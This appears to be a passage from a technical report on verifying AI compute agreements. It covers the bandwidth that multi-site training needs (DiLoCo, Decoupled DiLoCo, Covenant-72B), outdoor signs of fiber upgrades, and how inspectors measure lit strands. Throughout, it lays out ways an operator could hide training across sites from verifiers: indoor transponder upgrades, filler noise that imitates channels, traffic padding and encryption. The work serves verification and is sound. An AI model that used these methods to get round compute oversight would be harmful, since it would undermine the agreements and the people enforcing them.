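| 1 trillion | 0.2 seconds | 80 Tb/s | 2 pairs |
| 1 trillion | 5 seconds (one step) | 3.2 Tb/s | 4 channels |
| 1 trillion | 2,500 seconds (500 steps) | 6.4 Gb/s | Less than 1% of a channel |

The highest rate in the table is about 900,000 times the lowest. Model size accounts for a factor of 72, and the time allowed accounts for a factor of 12,500.

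A site can spread an exchange over a whole step by sending data while its chips keep calculating. The chips work out the gradient one layer at a time, starting with the last layer, so the site can send each layer's gradient while the chips work on earlier layers. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this in production. Meta sends each layer's gradient during the second half of a step, and the updated parameters shortly before the next step needs them. The result is mathematically the same as if the chips had stopped to wait for the data. In practice the overlap is never perfect, and a link needs some spare capacity, so a real run might use six or eight channels where the table has four.

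The figures in the table also depend on how long each step takes. A larger cluster training the same model finishes each step sooner and needs a proportionally faster link. If a step took one second, the trillion-parameter model would need 16 Tb/s, or 20 channels, less than a third of what one pair can carry.

### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

In 2025, Nvidia published a test of multi-site training. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 GPUs at a single site in Chicago. They then put half the GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away, and trained the model again. The split system ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed.

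The engineers had each site add up its own gradients and send only the sums to the other site. They also cut the data into chunks and sent them while the chips were calculating. The signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as 1,000 km of fiber would explain, so the cable probably followed a much longer path or the equipment added delay. The delay in the test was still at least as long as the one between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, where light would need about 11 milliseconds for the round trip.

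Nvidia did not publish the bandwidth of the link or the length of a step. The gradient is 5.4 terabits at 16 bits per parameter, so if a step took 5 seconds, the link would have to carry 1.1 Tb/s, or two channels. The test shows that distance alone does not rule out ordinary data-parallel training. However, it used only two sites and far fewer chips than a frontier run.

### Exchanging results once in many steps

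The lowest rates in the table require a different training method. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how much each parameter has changed since the last exchange, and the sites average these changes. They apply the average to the last shared version of the model, with some momentum from earlier exchanges, and all continue training from the result. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the researchers could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

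The 6.4 Gb/s rate for a trillion-parameter model is an average, and the original DiLoCo could not run efficiently on a link that slow. Its sites stop training during an exchange and send the whole model at once. At 6.4 Gb/s the exchange would take 2,500 seconds, as long as the 500 training steps before it, so the chips would be idle half the time.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with three changes. The sites exchange a few layers at a time on a rotating schedule, instead of the whole model at once. They keep training while the data travel, and they round each number to 4 bits before sending it.

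The researchers tested Streaming DiLoCo on models with a billion parameters, exchanging each layer once every 100 steps. Over 25 billion tokens of training text, the ordinary method exchanged 441 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes, or 400 times less. The two models did about equally well at predicting text and answering test questions. The researchers estimated that over a 1 Gb/s link, the ordinary run would take 109 hours and the streaming run 53 minutes. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, Streaming DiLoCo needed a link of 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep the chips calculating 95% of the time, while the ordinary method needed about 300 Gb/s.

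With the settings from that experiment, a trillion-parameter model would need about 8 Gb/s on average, which is close to the figure for 500 steps at 16 bits. An operator can reach a very low rate by exchanging less often, sending fewer bits, or both.

### The cost in model quality

Training this way does not produce exactly the same model as ordinary data-parallel training, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows how much the loss changed when DiLoCo replaced data-parallel training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a positive number means DiLoCo produced a worse model.

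| Copies of the model | 35 million parameters | 550 million | 2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.7% | +1.1% |

More copies make the result worse, but less so for larger models. With two copies, the 2.4-billion-parameter model was slightly better than the ordinary one. Charles and colleagues predicted that larger models would keep this advantage, and their runs with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters confirmed it.

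A 1% change in loss matters more than it sounds. Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5, and extends this to a factor of six for 10,000 copies. By the same rule, using 23 sites would be equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 1.8. The operator might reduce this penalty by linking neighboring sites with ordinary data-parallel training and using DiLoCo only between the groups. An operator with two large sites, like Microsoft's pair, may lose no quality.

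### The largest runs so far

Google researchers have since removed the need for the sites to keep pace with each other. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, so a slow or offline site does not hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In the team's simulations of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary data-parallel training. Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on the team's tests, and those trained the ordinary way averaged 64.4%.

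In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), eight groups of chips matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters, while 16 groups did slightly worse in tests on a 2-billion-parameter model. The groups exchanged a twenty-fourth of the model at every step, which makes the traffic nearly constant. At that pace and 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps would need 133 Gb/s. This estimate is better supported than the 6.4 Gb/s figure because it does not assume 500 steps between exchanges, and it is still only a sixth of one channel's capacity.

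Rounding the updates to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32% and to 1 bit by 83%. Sites can send even less data if they keep track of what they left out. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet. Every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 most important of every 4,096 numbers in its update, at 2 bits each, and saved the remainder to add to later updates. This made the exchange 146 times smaller than a full one at 32 bits.

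The exchanges took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of calculation, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 Mb/s, which probably applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, allowing 4 Gb/s in total. It cannot have applied to a whole participant, because each one had to download about 17 updates of about 16 gigabits after compression. At 500 Mb/s, that would take about nine minutes instead of 70 seconds. At 4 Gb/s each, one 800 Gb/s channel could serve 200 participants.

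The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% and LLaMA scored 84.3%. The models used different data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the rare exchanges, but they do rule out a serious failure at this size.

None of these runs is near the frontier. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that runs of this size used about a thousandth of the computing power behind the largest models. The evidence so far suggests that the quality gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training narrows as models grow, but no published experiment compares the two for a trillion-parameter model. A verifier should therefore treat the lowest rates as plausible but unproven.

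### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers now use much of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers takes more chip time than learning from them. The chips that generate answers need only a recent copy of the model, and they return text rather than exchanging gradients.

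Developers often let the generating chips use a copy of the model that is two to five training steps old, so the chips can keep working while new parameters travel. Sending a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter means moving 16 terabits, which requires about 27 Gb/s if the generating sites get a new copy every ten minutes. The return traffic is much smaller, since a billion tokens at 32 bits each come to 32 gigabits.

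Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on answers generated by more than 800 machines connected over the internet. Epoch AI reports that these machines used four times as much computing power as the machines doing the training. At that ratio, a facility at its permitted size could do all the training for a run five times as large as it could handle alone, with other sites supplying the answers. The link between the facility and the other sites would look like an ordinary connection carrying software in one direction and text in the other.

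### When a run does need many pairs

One objection is that the largest developers exchange gradients at every step and build very large links to do it. Li and colleagues report that Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings since Llama 4. The links between buildings have an eighth to a third of the bandwidth available within a building. If a building had 50,000 GPUs with a 400 Gb/s port each, as in Epoch AI's scenario, an eighth would be 2.5 Pb/s, or 49 full fiber pairs, and a third would be 130 pairs.

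Meta also has reasons to keep working this way. Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the training result unchanged, because other methods would complicate the work of the people who tune and debug the model. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each token. The gradient still covers every expert, so the exchange grows with the number of experts. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model uses only 4 trillion parameters for each token, but training it requires exchanging gradients for all 72 trillion.

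But Meta built more bandwidth than the minimum its training runs need. Nearly all messages between its buildings arrive within 85 microseconds, the time light takes to travel about 17 km through fiber, and a company can install many fiber pairs cheaply over that distance. Only 11.3% of the training traffic crosses between buildings.

Engineers can also avoid sending gradients between buildings by putting some of the model's layers in one building and the rest in another, so that only intermediate results cross the link. In a test with a 40-billion-parameter, 128-expert model and a link with a sixteenth of the internal bandwidth, this arrangement was 49% faster than data-parallel training between the buildings. The link-rate formula can therefore overstate the rate an operator needs for models of this kind.

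The objection holds for a run like Epoch AI's, in which a 72-trillion-parameter model exchanges all its gradients in a fifth of a second. A verifier who was sure that a link had only ten working pairs with today's optics could rule out that run as described. The operator could still train the same model by spreading each exchange over the training step, which takes five pairs. WhiteFibre's 12-strand lease, with a capacity of about 307 Tb/s, would be enough if the exchange overlapped well with computation.

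For a trillion-parameter model, the number of fiber pairs hardly matters. A single pair (two strands) can carry 16 times the 3.2 Tb/s that ordinary data-parallel training needs when each exchange takes a whole step, so one pair is enough even if DiLoCo does not work at the frontier. Counting cables or strands therefore cannot establish that two connected sites are training separately.

A limit on the number of fiber pairs could still force an operator to adopt a less familiar training method, accept a slower run or lose some quality. These drawbacks would be greatest for very large models spread over many sites. If the operator used DiLoCo, however, even removing every dedicated cable might not prevent the training, because a data center's ordinary internet connection can carry several gigabits per second.

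Epoch AI doubts that volunteers training over the internet will catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because they will struggle to gather enough chips. But a company with several large data centers, each just below a size cap, already has the chips.

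## Outside signs of added capacity

A company with data centers in several places would still need bandwidth between them. Whether outsiders could notice added capacity depends mainly on how far apart the sites are and how many fiber pairs the company lights. Two sites 50 km apart can gain several petabits per second without any change outdoors. Over 700 miles, the same increase requires work in a dozen or more amplifier huts, and with older equipment it would require new buildings at every amplifier site.

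### New transponders on a lit pair

In the worked example, switching on the 352 unused channels of the eight equipped pairs requires 352 transponders at each end and raises lit capacity from 128 to 410 Tb/s. All of this work happens indoors. Xenos (2026), in *Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks*, gives a limit of 32 plug-in modules per unit of rack height for current routers, so the 352 modules at each end would take up 11 units, about a quarter of a rack.

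The new modules also use little electricity. AscentOptics, which sells such modules, lists 26 to 30 watts for the long-reach 800 Gb/s type. At 30 watts each, the new modules would draw about 11 kilowatts at each end, or 0.004% of the load of a 300-megawatt site.

The huts along the route would look and behave much as before. Operators often keep the amplifiers' workload steady as they add channels. When a strand carries both the C and L bands, some power shifts from one band to the other inside the glass, so a sudden change in the number of channels can disturb the rest. To prevent this, Nokia's *Optical line system evolution for the AI era* describes filling both bands with noise from the first day, then replacing the noise with data one channel at a time. The amplifiers handle about the same amount of light throughout, so the hut's electricity use hardly changes.

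Ordinary data-parallel training of a trillion-parameter model needs only about four channels if each exchange can take a whole 5-second step. Those channels require eight modules in total, which a technician could carry in a small bag.

An older line system that uses only the C band is an exception once its channels are full, because adding the L band requires work in every hut.

### A newly lit pair on a short route

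Cisco (2026) gives its 800 Gb/s modules a range of 75 to 80 km without an amplifier. This range probably applies to a single channel, because the filters that combine many channels also absorb light. An operator filling a fiber pair with 64 channels would normally add amplifiers at both ends, inside the data centers.

Amplifiers at the ends of a link allow it to be longer. The industry standard for these modules covers links of 80 to 120 km in a single span, meaning with no amplifier between the ends, according to Converge Digest's *OIF releases 800ZR coherent interface implementation agreement updates to 400ZR IA*. After 120 km of ordinary fiber, about 1/250 of the light remains, which is enough for the amplifier at the receiving end to use.

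Within this distance, lighting more pairs changes nothing visible outdoors. The 118 pairs that carry 6 Pb/s in Epoch AI's scenario could connect two sites 100 km apart without any huts. WhiteFibre's two data centers, 83 km apart, are also close enough to do without huts.

Outdoor work is necessary only if splicers have to join gaps in the strands or the route needs new cable. Once the strands run from building to building, the operator can make every later upgrade indoors. An observer could use a map to find pairs of sites within 120 km of each other, but would need access to the buildings to learn how much data the fiber between them carries.

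### Why long routes need huts

On longer routes the operator has to amplify the light along the way. Optical Connections (2026), a trade magazine, gives the usual amplifier spacing as 60 to 100 km, and Nokia gives 60 to 80 km. A 700-mile route would therefore need 11 to 18 amplifier locations.

Zayo's 622-mile route from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, falls within this range. Its 13 amplifier sites divide it into 14 spans averaging about 71 km. Telecom Ramblings' *Zayo Finishes Inland Route to Pacific Northwest* (2025) also reports 13 sites.

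The spacing depends on more than the light. In its application for a US government grant, Zayo (2025) planned 25 sites on the same route, about 25 miles apart. The company described them as access points, so it probably wanted more places for rural internet providers to connect. The number of sites on a route therefore reflects its length and its owner's business, and is a poor guide to how many pairs are lit.

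The huts are easy to find. Zayo describes precast concrete shelters with their own power supply, four hours of battery backup and a generator that can run for 24 hours. Each one needs a graded site and a foundation. Zayo budgeted $3.3 million for the huts on the 432 miles it had yet to build. One hut every 25 miles would make about 17 huts, at roughly $190,000 each.

Construction also produces records. Zayo needed permits from state agencies, and the federal agency that funded the project ordered the company to stop work until an environmental assessment was complete. A company that paid for its own route over private land might file fewer documents, but satellites could still photograph the buildings.

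Hollow-core fiber could reduce the number of huts a route needs. Nokia puts the lowest loss achieved so far at 0.04 decibels per kilometer, a fifth of the figure for ordinary fiber. At that rate, light would lose as much over 400 km of hollow-core fiber as over 80 km of ordinary fiber, so a 700-mile route might need only two huts. However, the operator would have to install new cable along the whole route, and fiber in the ground usually loses more light than the best samples.

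### How 22 huts became one

Until recently, the number of huts at each location gave a good idea of how much a long route could carry. Xenos counts 4 fiber pairs per rack and 16 per hut in older designs. At 51.2 Tb/s per pair, one hut could pass about 0.8 Pb/s. To carry more, an operator had to build another hut at every amplifier location.

Xenos's example is a 20 Pb/s network, which would need 22 huts at each location. That count is roughly right. Twenty-two huts hold 352 fiber pairs, so each pair would have to carry 57 Tb/s, slightly more than the 51.2 Tb/s carried by a pair filled with 800 Gb/s channels. At 51.2 Tb/s per pair, the network would need 391 pairs and 25 huts at each location. A route with 13 locations would then have 325 huts, too many to hide from satellites. Xenos called the example "extreme" in Fierce Network's *Ciena makes the case for hyper-rail photonics in data center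 fiber networks*, so it should not be treated as a typical link.

New amplifiers have removed the need for most of those buildings. WWT's *Key Takeaways from the Optical Fiber Communications 2026 Conference* reports that Ciena, Nokia and Cisco all presented compact designs around the time of the March 2026 conference. Each module amplifies several fiber pairs, which share parts such as pump lasers and monitoring equipment. The table gives the makers' own figures, from announcements by Ciena and Cisco and from Nokia's *When AI meets line systems*.

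| Maker | Fiber pairs per rack | Cut in power | Cut in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciena | 128 | Up to 75% | 85% |
| Nokia | 160 | Over 60% | – |
| Cisco | – | 75% | 80% |

Four racks of Ciena's amplifiers in a hut could serve 512 fiber pairs, enough for the whole 20 Pb/s network. The amplifiers for Epoch AI's 6 Pb/s link would fit in a single rack. Ciena is also making versions for older huts, according to Fierce Network, so an operator may not have to change the building.

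The claim that one hut is enough holds for floor space but does not account for electricity. Ciena advertises 32 times as many pairs per rack, but an 85% cut in space would allow only about seven times as many. If 128 new amplifiers fill a rack, about 19 of the old ones should have filled it too. Nokia gives a similar figure for current equipment, with four pairs taking eight rack units and a full rack holding 20 pairs, whereas Xenos counts only four pairs per rack.

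Much of the old rack was probably empty because the hut could not power any more equipment. Nokia describes a typical hut as having room for one rack and at most 3 kilowatts of power. Cisco estimates that such a hut can support four or five sets of amplifiers, which works out to 600 to 750 watts per pair.

Power also limits the new amplifiers. If they use 75% less power, each pair needs 150 to 190 watts, and a 3-kilowatt hut can support 16 to 20 pairs instead of four or five. That could raise the hut's capacity from about 0.26 Pb/s to about 1 Pb/s. Running 128 pairs would require 19 to 24 kilowatts. The 20 Pb/s network would need 59 to 73 kilowatts at each location, about six times as much as 16 of the older pairs.

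An operator can therefore add up to about a petabit per second on a long route, even one with small huts, without new buildings or more power. That is about four times the 230 Tb/s that Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need if each exchange took a whole training step. Adding hundreds of new fiber pairs, however, would require a much larger power supply at every hut.

Most huts probably still have older amplifiers. Nokia planned to start selling its compact design in the second half of 2026, and Ciena announced its first order in June. An observer who counts huts can still set a rough upper limit on the capacity of many existing routes, but that limit will become less useful as owners replace the equipment.

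New routes are a harder problem because their owners have ordinary reasons to build large huts from the start. Nokia reports that 128 or more pairs now typically connect an AI company's regional data centers. In Fierce Network's *Cisco debuts optical line system, pluggables to reduce power and footprint*, Bill Gartner, who runs Cisco's optical business, also mentioned 128 fibers passing through one amplifier site. An operator could openly build a hut with 25 kilowatts of power for future growth, light a few pairs and add the rest years later. Photographs would show the construction but not the later upgrade.

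### Electricity at the data centers

At 30 watts each, the 7,500 transponders at each end of a 6 Pb/s link draw 225 kilowatts, or 0.075% of the power of a 300-megawatt site.

Only a very large error in the wattage would change the conclusion. Marvell's *Five things to know about the future of long distance optics* gives about 4.5 watts per 100 Gb/s for modules from 2017. Even at that rate, an 800 Gb/s channel would use 36 watts, and the whole link would use 0.09% of the site's power. Switches and cooling add to the load, but even if they tripled it, the share would stay below 0.3%.

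Each site in Epoch AI's ring has two such links, so its transponders would draw 450 kilowatts. The average site has about 435 megawatts (10 gigawatts spread over 23 sites), so the transponders would still use only about 0.1% of its power.

Microsoft's Atlanta site has about 830 watts of electrical capacity for computing per H100-equivalent. The transponders for one 6 Pb/s link would use as much power as 270 of the site's 769,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody can estimate a data center's load from its outdoor cooling equipment accurately enough to detect that difference. The 7,500 transponder modules would fill only about six racks, at 32 per rack unit.

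### Equipment orders in a tight market

Suppliers may know about a large upgrade long before anyone could photograph it. Jimmy Yu of the research firm Dell'Oro told Fierce Network that Cisco, Ciena and Nokia make about 90% of optical transport sales to cloud providers. An investigator with the power to demand sales records would therefore have few companies to approach, though a Chinese operator would probably buy from Huawei or ZTE instead.

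The equipment is also hard to get. RETN, a network operator, said in November 2026 that orders that used to take about three months now generally take 12 to 15, and some take 18 or more (EconoTimes, *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%*, 2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* reports that some suppliers are quoting delivery dates in 2028. The market grew 24% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, a figure also reported in Blackman's *Best RAN growth in five years, but 5G outlook remains flat* (2026). Sales to large North American cloud companies grew 75%, and Yu believes they would have more than doubled if suppliers had been able to meet demand.

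The shortage could extend the breakout time for a large upgrade to a year or more for an operator that has no equipment in hand. It protects much less against a company that already runs a big network, because technicians can move modules from a less important link.

Companies could also stockpile equipment. Ciena's executives told investors in June 2026 that they saw no sign of this and that customers were installing equipment as it arrived, according to 鲍's *Ciena电话会*. The executives had an interest in saying so, since investors worry that customers with full warehouses will cancel orders. But their claim is plausible, because customers wait a year for deliveries.

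Public information about orders is vague. On the same call, Ciena announced its first order for the compact amplifiers, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, from an unnamed leading cloud company. Fierce Network's *Ciena’s optical orders soar* reports that three of the largest cloud companies had chosen Ciena for "scale across" training, the industry's term for linking AI clusters in separate data centers. Outsiders could learn from this that such links were planned, but not which sites they would connect. A carrier may also buy and run the equipment for a customer, in which case the order is in the carrier's name.

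The larger an order is, the more useful it is as evidence. At the assumed price of $10,000 per module, the 15,000 modules for a 6 Pb/s link would cost $150 million, about a tenth of the $1.57 billion in revenue that Ciena reported for the quarter. A supplier could hardly overlook an order that large. The 704 modules in the worked example would cost about $7 million. Eight modules, enough for the trillion-parameter model, would cost $80,000. Cisco alone has 450 customers for long-distance modules, so a purchase that small would not attract attention.

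Even a very large order shows only that a company is adding bandwidth, which an agreement might allow. RETN says 80% to 90% of the AI-related requests it receives are for private links, dark fiber or dedicated connections. A verifier who treated every such request as suspicious would have far too many to investigate.

### Power upgrades, visits and people who know

To put 118 pairs through a small hut, the owner would have to raise its power supply from 3 to about 20 kilowatts. The hut would also need more power-conversion equipment and cooling. If the owner kept to Zayo's standard of four hours of backup, the batteries would have to store about 80 kilowatt-hours instead of 12. A larger generator or cooling unit might be visible from the road.

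However, the power company might not have to do anything. An ordinary 200-amp connection to an American house can supply up to 48 kilowatts, so some huts may already have enough power. Meter readings would be better evidence than photographs, because the hut's electricity use would rise about sevenfold. But several carriers can share a hut, and the readings would not show whose equipment caused the increase.

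Technicians also have to visit every hut. For 118 pairs, 236 strands enter each building and 236 leave it, so a crew has to connect 472 fiber ends and install eight of Ciena's 16-pair amplifier units, which could take several days per hut. An observer watching one hut would see a van outside for longer than usual, which could equally mean a repair. Long visits to all 13 huts within a few weeks would be much harder to explain as repairs, but someone would have to watch the whole route to notice them.

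The work at the ends is larger but happens out of sight. According to an article on longform.social, technicians connect more than 1,000 parts by hand for ten fibers. If the same ratio applied to pairs, 118 pairs would involve about 12,000 parts at each end.

Suppliers are trying to reduce this labor. Xenos and Nokia describe a full-spectrum transponder, one unit that fills a whole fiber pair. If each unit carried 51.2 Tb/s, technicians would install 118 at each end instead of 7,500 modules. Nokia lists the design among possible longer-term developments, so large upgrades still take many hours of skilled work.

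An upgrade that takes more hours of work is also known to more people. On a long route, they would include contractors, suppliers and the owners of the amplifier huts, as well as the operator's engineers. Any of them could report the upgrade, although a technician who connects amplifiers in rural Nevada may not know what the link is for. Adding channels to a lit pair takes only a few engineers, who may consider it routine. The staff who run the training job are more likely to understand the link's purpose, because they have to divide the work between sites whatever the length of the cable. Their reports could be valuable, but nobody can count on receiving them.

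### The three cases compared

The table shows these signs for the 352 new channels in the worked example, for one full pair over 100 km, and for 391 full pairs over 700 miles with 13 amplifier locations. The module costs are based on an assumed price of $10,000 per module.

| Sign | New transponders on lit pairs | One new pair on a short route | 391 new pairs on a long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| New huts | None | None | About 25 per location with older amplifiers; possibly none with compact ones |
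| Power at each hut | Almost no change | No huts | 59 to 73 kW with compact amplifiers |
| Share of a 300 MW site's power | 0.004% | Under 0.001% | 0.25% |
| Modules to order | 704, about $7 million | 128, about $1.3 million | About 50,000, or $500 million |
| Technicians' visits | Data centers only | Data centers, plus splice points if the pair has gaps | Data centers and all 13 locations |
| People who know | A few engineers | A few engineers and perhaps the carrier that leases the pair | Many people at several companies |
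| Chance that outsiders notice | Very low | Very low, or low if crews must splice | High if huts need new buildings or power; moderate if the owner prepared them in advance |

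## Measuring whether a strand is lit and how much data it carries

An inspector inside the buildings at the ends of a cable can learn far more than an observer on the road. For each strand, the inspector needs to know whether it carries light, how many channels the light contains, what data rate those channels run at, and how much of the data is useful. No single instrument measures all four.

### Whether there is light

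An optical power meter is a light sensor with a socket for a fiber connector. The inspector unplugs a strand, connects it to the meter and reads the total power of the arriving light across all wavelengths. A typical meter can detect as little as a ten-millionth of a milliwatt, far less than a working link delivers.

An inspector can still mistake a lit strand for a dark one. Each strand of a pair normally carries light in one direction, so the inspector has to measure at the end where the light arrives. At the sending end, unplugging the strand disconnects it from its laser, so even a strand in use reads as dark. Many amplified systems also cut their laser power within seconds when someone unplugs a strand, to protect people's eyes, so an inspector who looks at the meter too late would miss the light.

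A clip-on live-fiber detector can check whether a strand is lit without unplugging it. It bends the strand slightly so that a little light escapes through the side, and its sensors detect which way the light is traveling. It works at either end, but the bend weakens the signal and can disturb a link that has little light to spare. Fiber designed for tight bends leaks much less light. On a ribbon of 12 strands, the detector may show only that at least one is live.

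Neither instrument distinguishes light carrying customer data from other light. An amplifier with no channels still emits noise, and line systems send a small management signal from hut to hut. A strand with only these would register as lit on a power meter although it carries no customer data.

The optical time-domain reflectometer, which technicians use to test a strand before lighting it, is better for tracing where a strand goes. If an operator says that a strand ends in a cabinet 10 km away but reflections come from 80 km, the operator's statement is wrong. On a live strand, the inspector has to use a wavelength outside the data channels, such as 1,650 nanometers, because the pulses may otherwise disturb them. Ordinary amplifiers also block light traveling backward, so the test usually reaches only the nearest hut, and checking a 700-mile route would mean testing every span separately.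 The reflections do not show whether the strand ends at a transponder that someone has switched off.

### How many channels there are

An optical spectrum analyzer separates light by wavelength and plots the power at each one. Each channel appears as a hump, so on a pair with empty slots the inspector can count the humps. Most amplifiers have a monitoring socket that gives out about 1% of the light, which is enough for the analyzer, and the link keeps running during the measurement.

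The width of a hump indicates the symbol rate, which limits the data rate. A standard 800 Gb/s channel is about 118 gigahertz wide. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, Shannon's formula gives a limit of nearly 1,190 Gb/s for that width (2 × 118 × 5.03). A module that slowed to 400 Gb/s by putting fewer bits on each symbol would produce almost the same hump. The analyzer therefore gives only a maximum for each channel, and the true rate may be a third of it.

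It also cannot reliably distinguish a data channel from noise of the same width, and operators often fill empty slots with noise on purpose.

### Filler light

The filler is amplified spontaneous emission (ASE), the random light that an optical amplifier produces by itself. It keeps the amplifiers' load steady until real channels replace it, slot by slot. It is mainly used undersea, according to Bell Labs' *ASE Noise Loading for Terrestrial WDM Applications*, because one repair at sea can cost over $1 million and a constant load allows simpler amplifiers with fewer parts to fail. Nokia describes an undersea terminal with a noise generator permanently attached. On land, software has adjusted the amplifiers to handle changing loads for more than 20 years, and Bell Labs considers the two methods equally good. Some suppliers offer both, so an inspector can't assume either way whether a full spectrum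 on a land cable is filler.

Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Wideband AR-HCF Transmission Under Variable Network Traffic*, calculated how much filler matters on a 960 km link with 96 channels. In their model, removing 80% of the channels from ordinary fiber changed a remaining channel's signal-to-noise ratio by up to 1.52 decibels, a factor of about 1.4. In hollow-core fiber at the same power per channel, the change was 0.0016 decibels. Operators of hollow-core cables may therefore have less reason to use filler, which would make a spectrum reading more informative. They would still need fast amplifier control, because a sudden loss of 85% of the channels raised the modeled amplifiers' gain by 8.8 decibels without correction.

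Filler noise can look like separate data channels in the optical spectrum. In *Employing Channel Probing to Derive End-of-Life Service Margins for Optical Spectrum Services* (2023), researchers shaped noise into 88 separate dummy channels in a laboratory. On the live network of HEAnet, which serves Irish universities and schools, they sent three real 200 Gb/s signals beside a 75 GHz-wide block of noise that imitated a fourth. Anyone estimating the group's data rate by counting peaks in the spectrum would have arrived at 800 Gb/s instead of 600.

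Operators' own software can also report noise as a signal. Cisco describes a fault in which one of its management programs reported amplifier noise as the power of unused channels. The fault did not affect traffic, but an inspector relying on those readings would have wrongly reported the channels as in use.

### What data rate the channels run at

A coherent receiver, like the one in a transponder, can distinguish data from noise, tuning to one channel at a time. After correcting for dispersion, it plots each symbol as a dot. Data form a regular pattern, such as 16 clusters on each polarization, while noise forms a shapeless cloud. Data also have a steady symbol rate, which noise lacks.

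The inspector can calculate the data rate from the pattern and the symbol rate, after subtracting the overhead. If the signal follows a published standard, the receiver can also recover the bits.

Proprietary formats are harder to read. Some use many closely spaced dots and send the strong ones less often, so after a long route the picture can look like noise. An inspector may then need the supplier's own receiver. Wide channels are also hard to capture. *Non-sliced Optical Arbitrary Waveform Measurement (OAWM) Using a Silicon Photonic Receiver Chip* (2023) analyzes a receiver with a bandwidth of 170 gigahertz and finds that amplifier noise is the main source of noise at large bandwidths. A bandwidth of 170 gigahertz is enough for a standard 800 Gb/s channel but not for the 200-gigahertz channels of Ciena's newest long-distance transponder.

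An operator could help by switching off the noise generator for a few minutes, because any hump that remained would not be filler from that generator. The operator might reasonably refuse on a busy link, because the change in load could disturb other channels.

### How much of the data is useful

An optical channel transmits at its full rate even when it carries no traffic. When an Ethernet port has no packets to send, it sends idle symbols to keep the two ends synchronized. The light from an idle 800 Gb/s channel therefore looks much like the light from a full one.

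Port counters record the bytes passing through a port, so two readings give the average traffic between them. A counter restarts from zero when it is full. On a fully loaded 800 Gb/s port, an old 32-bit byte counter does this every 43 milliseconds, while a 64-bit counter lasts more than five years. The bigger weakness is that the readings come from the operator's own software. An inspector can compare the bytes sent at one end of the fiber with the bytes received at the other, but a dishonest operator may control both ends.

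Encrypting packets individually doesn't hide how much data a link carries, because each encrypted packet is nearly the same length as the original. MACsec, a common method for Ethernet links, adds up to 32 bytes, or about 2% of a 1,500-byte packet. Data-parallel training of a trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps needs 3.2 Tb/s, which MACsec would raise to about 3.3 Tb/s. Some transponders instead encrypt the whole stream, including the idle symbols sent between packets. A device on the fiber beyond them would record a constant full rate, and only equipment before the encryption could count the real packets.

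Operators can also pad their traffic with dummy packets, which they may do for an innocent reason such as hiding when customers are active. If the owner of the 864-strand cable padded all 160 channels, the counters would always show 128 Tb/s, although the useful traffic might be 51 Tb/s one day and almost nothing the next. The reading would also stay the same if the owner replaced overnight backups with gradients.

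Measured volume is an upper bound on useful data, so a low reading is more informative than a high one. If every link out of a site averaged 100 Mb/s for a month, the site could not have exchanged results at the 6.4 Gb/s needed to share a trillion-parameter model's results once every 500 training steps. An average of 3.2 Tb/s would be much weaker evidence that such an exchange took place, because copying files could also produce it.

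The timing of the traffic might help identify training, since exchanging gradients at every step can produce regular bursts. But developers already spread exchanges over time, and padding the traffic would hide the bursts completely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the related idea of classifying work by the communication between chips inside a server, but warns that this may not distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model, because both split work among chips.

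### Network taps

A verifier has to examine the packets to learn what the data are, and a network tap copies them from the link. A passive tap is a piece of glass that splits the light, sending most of it onward and the rest to a monitor. An active tap receives the data, copies them and retransmits them.

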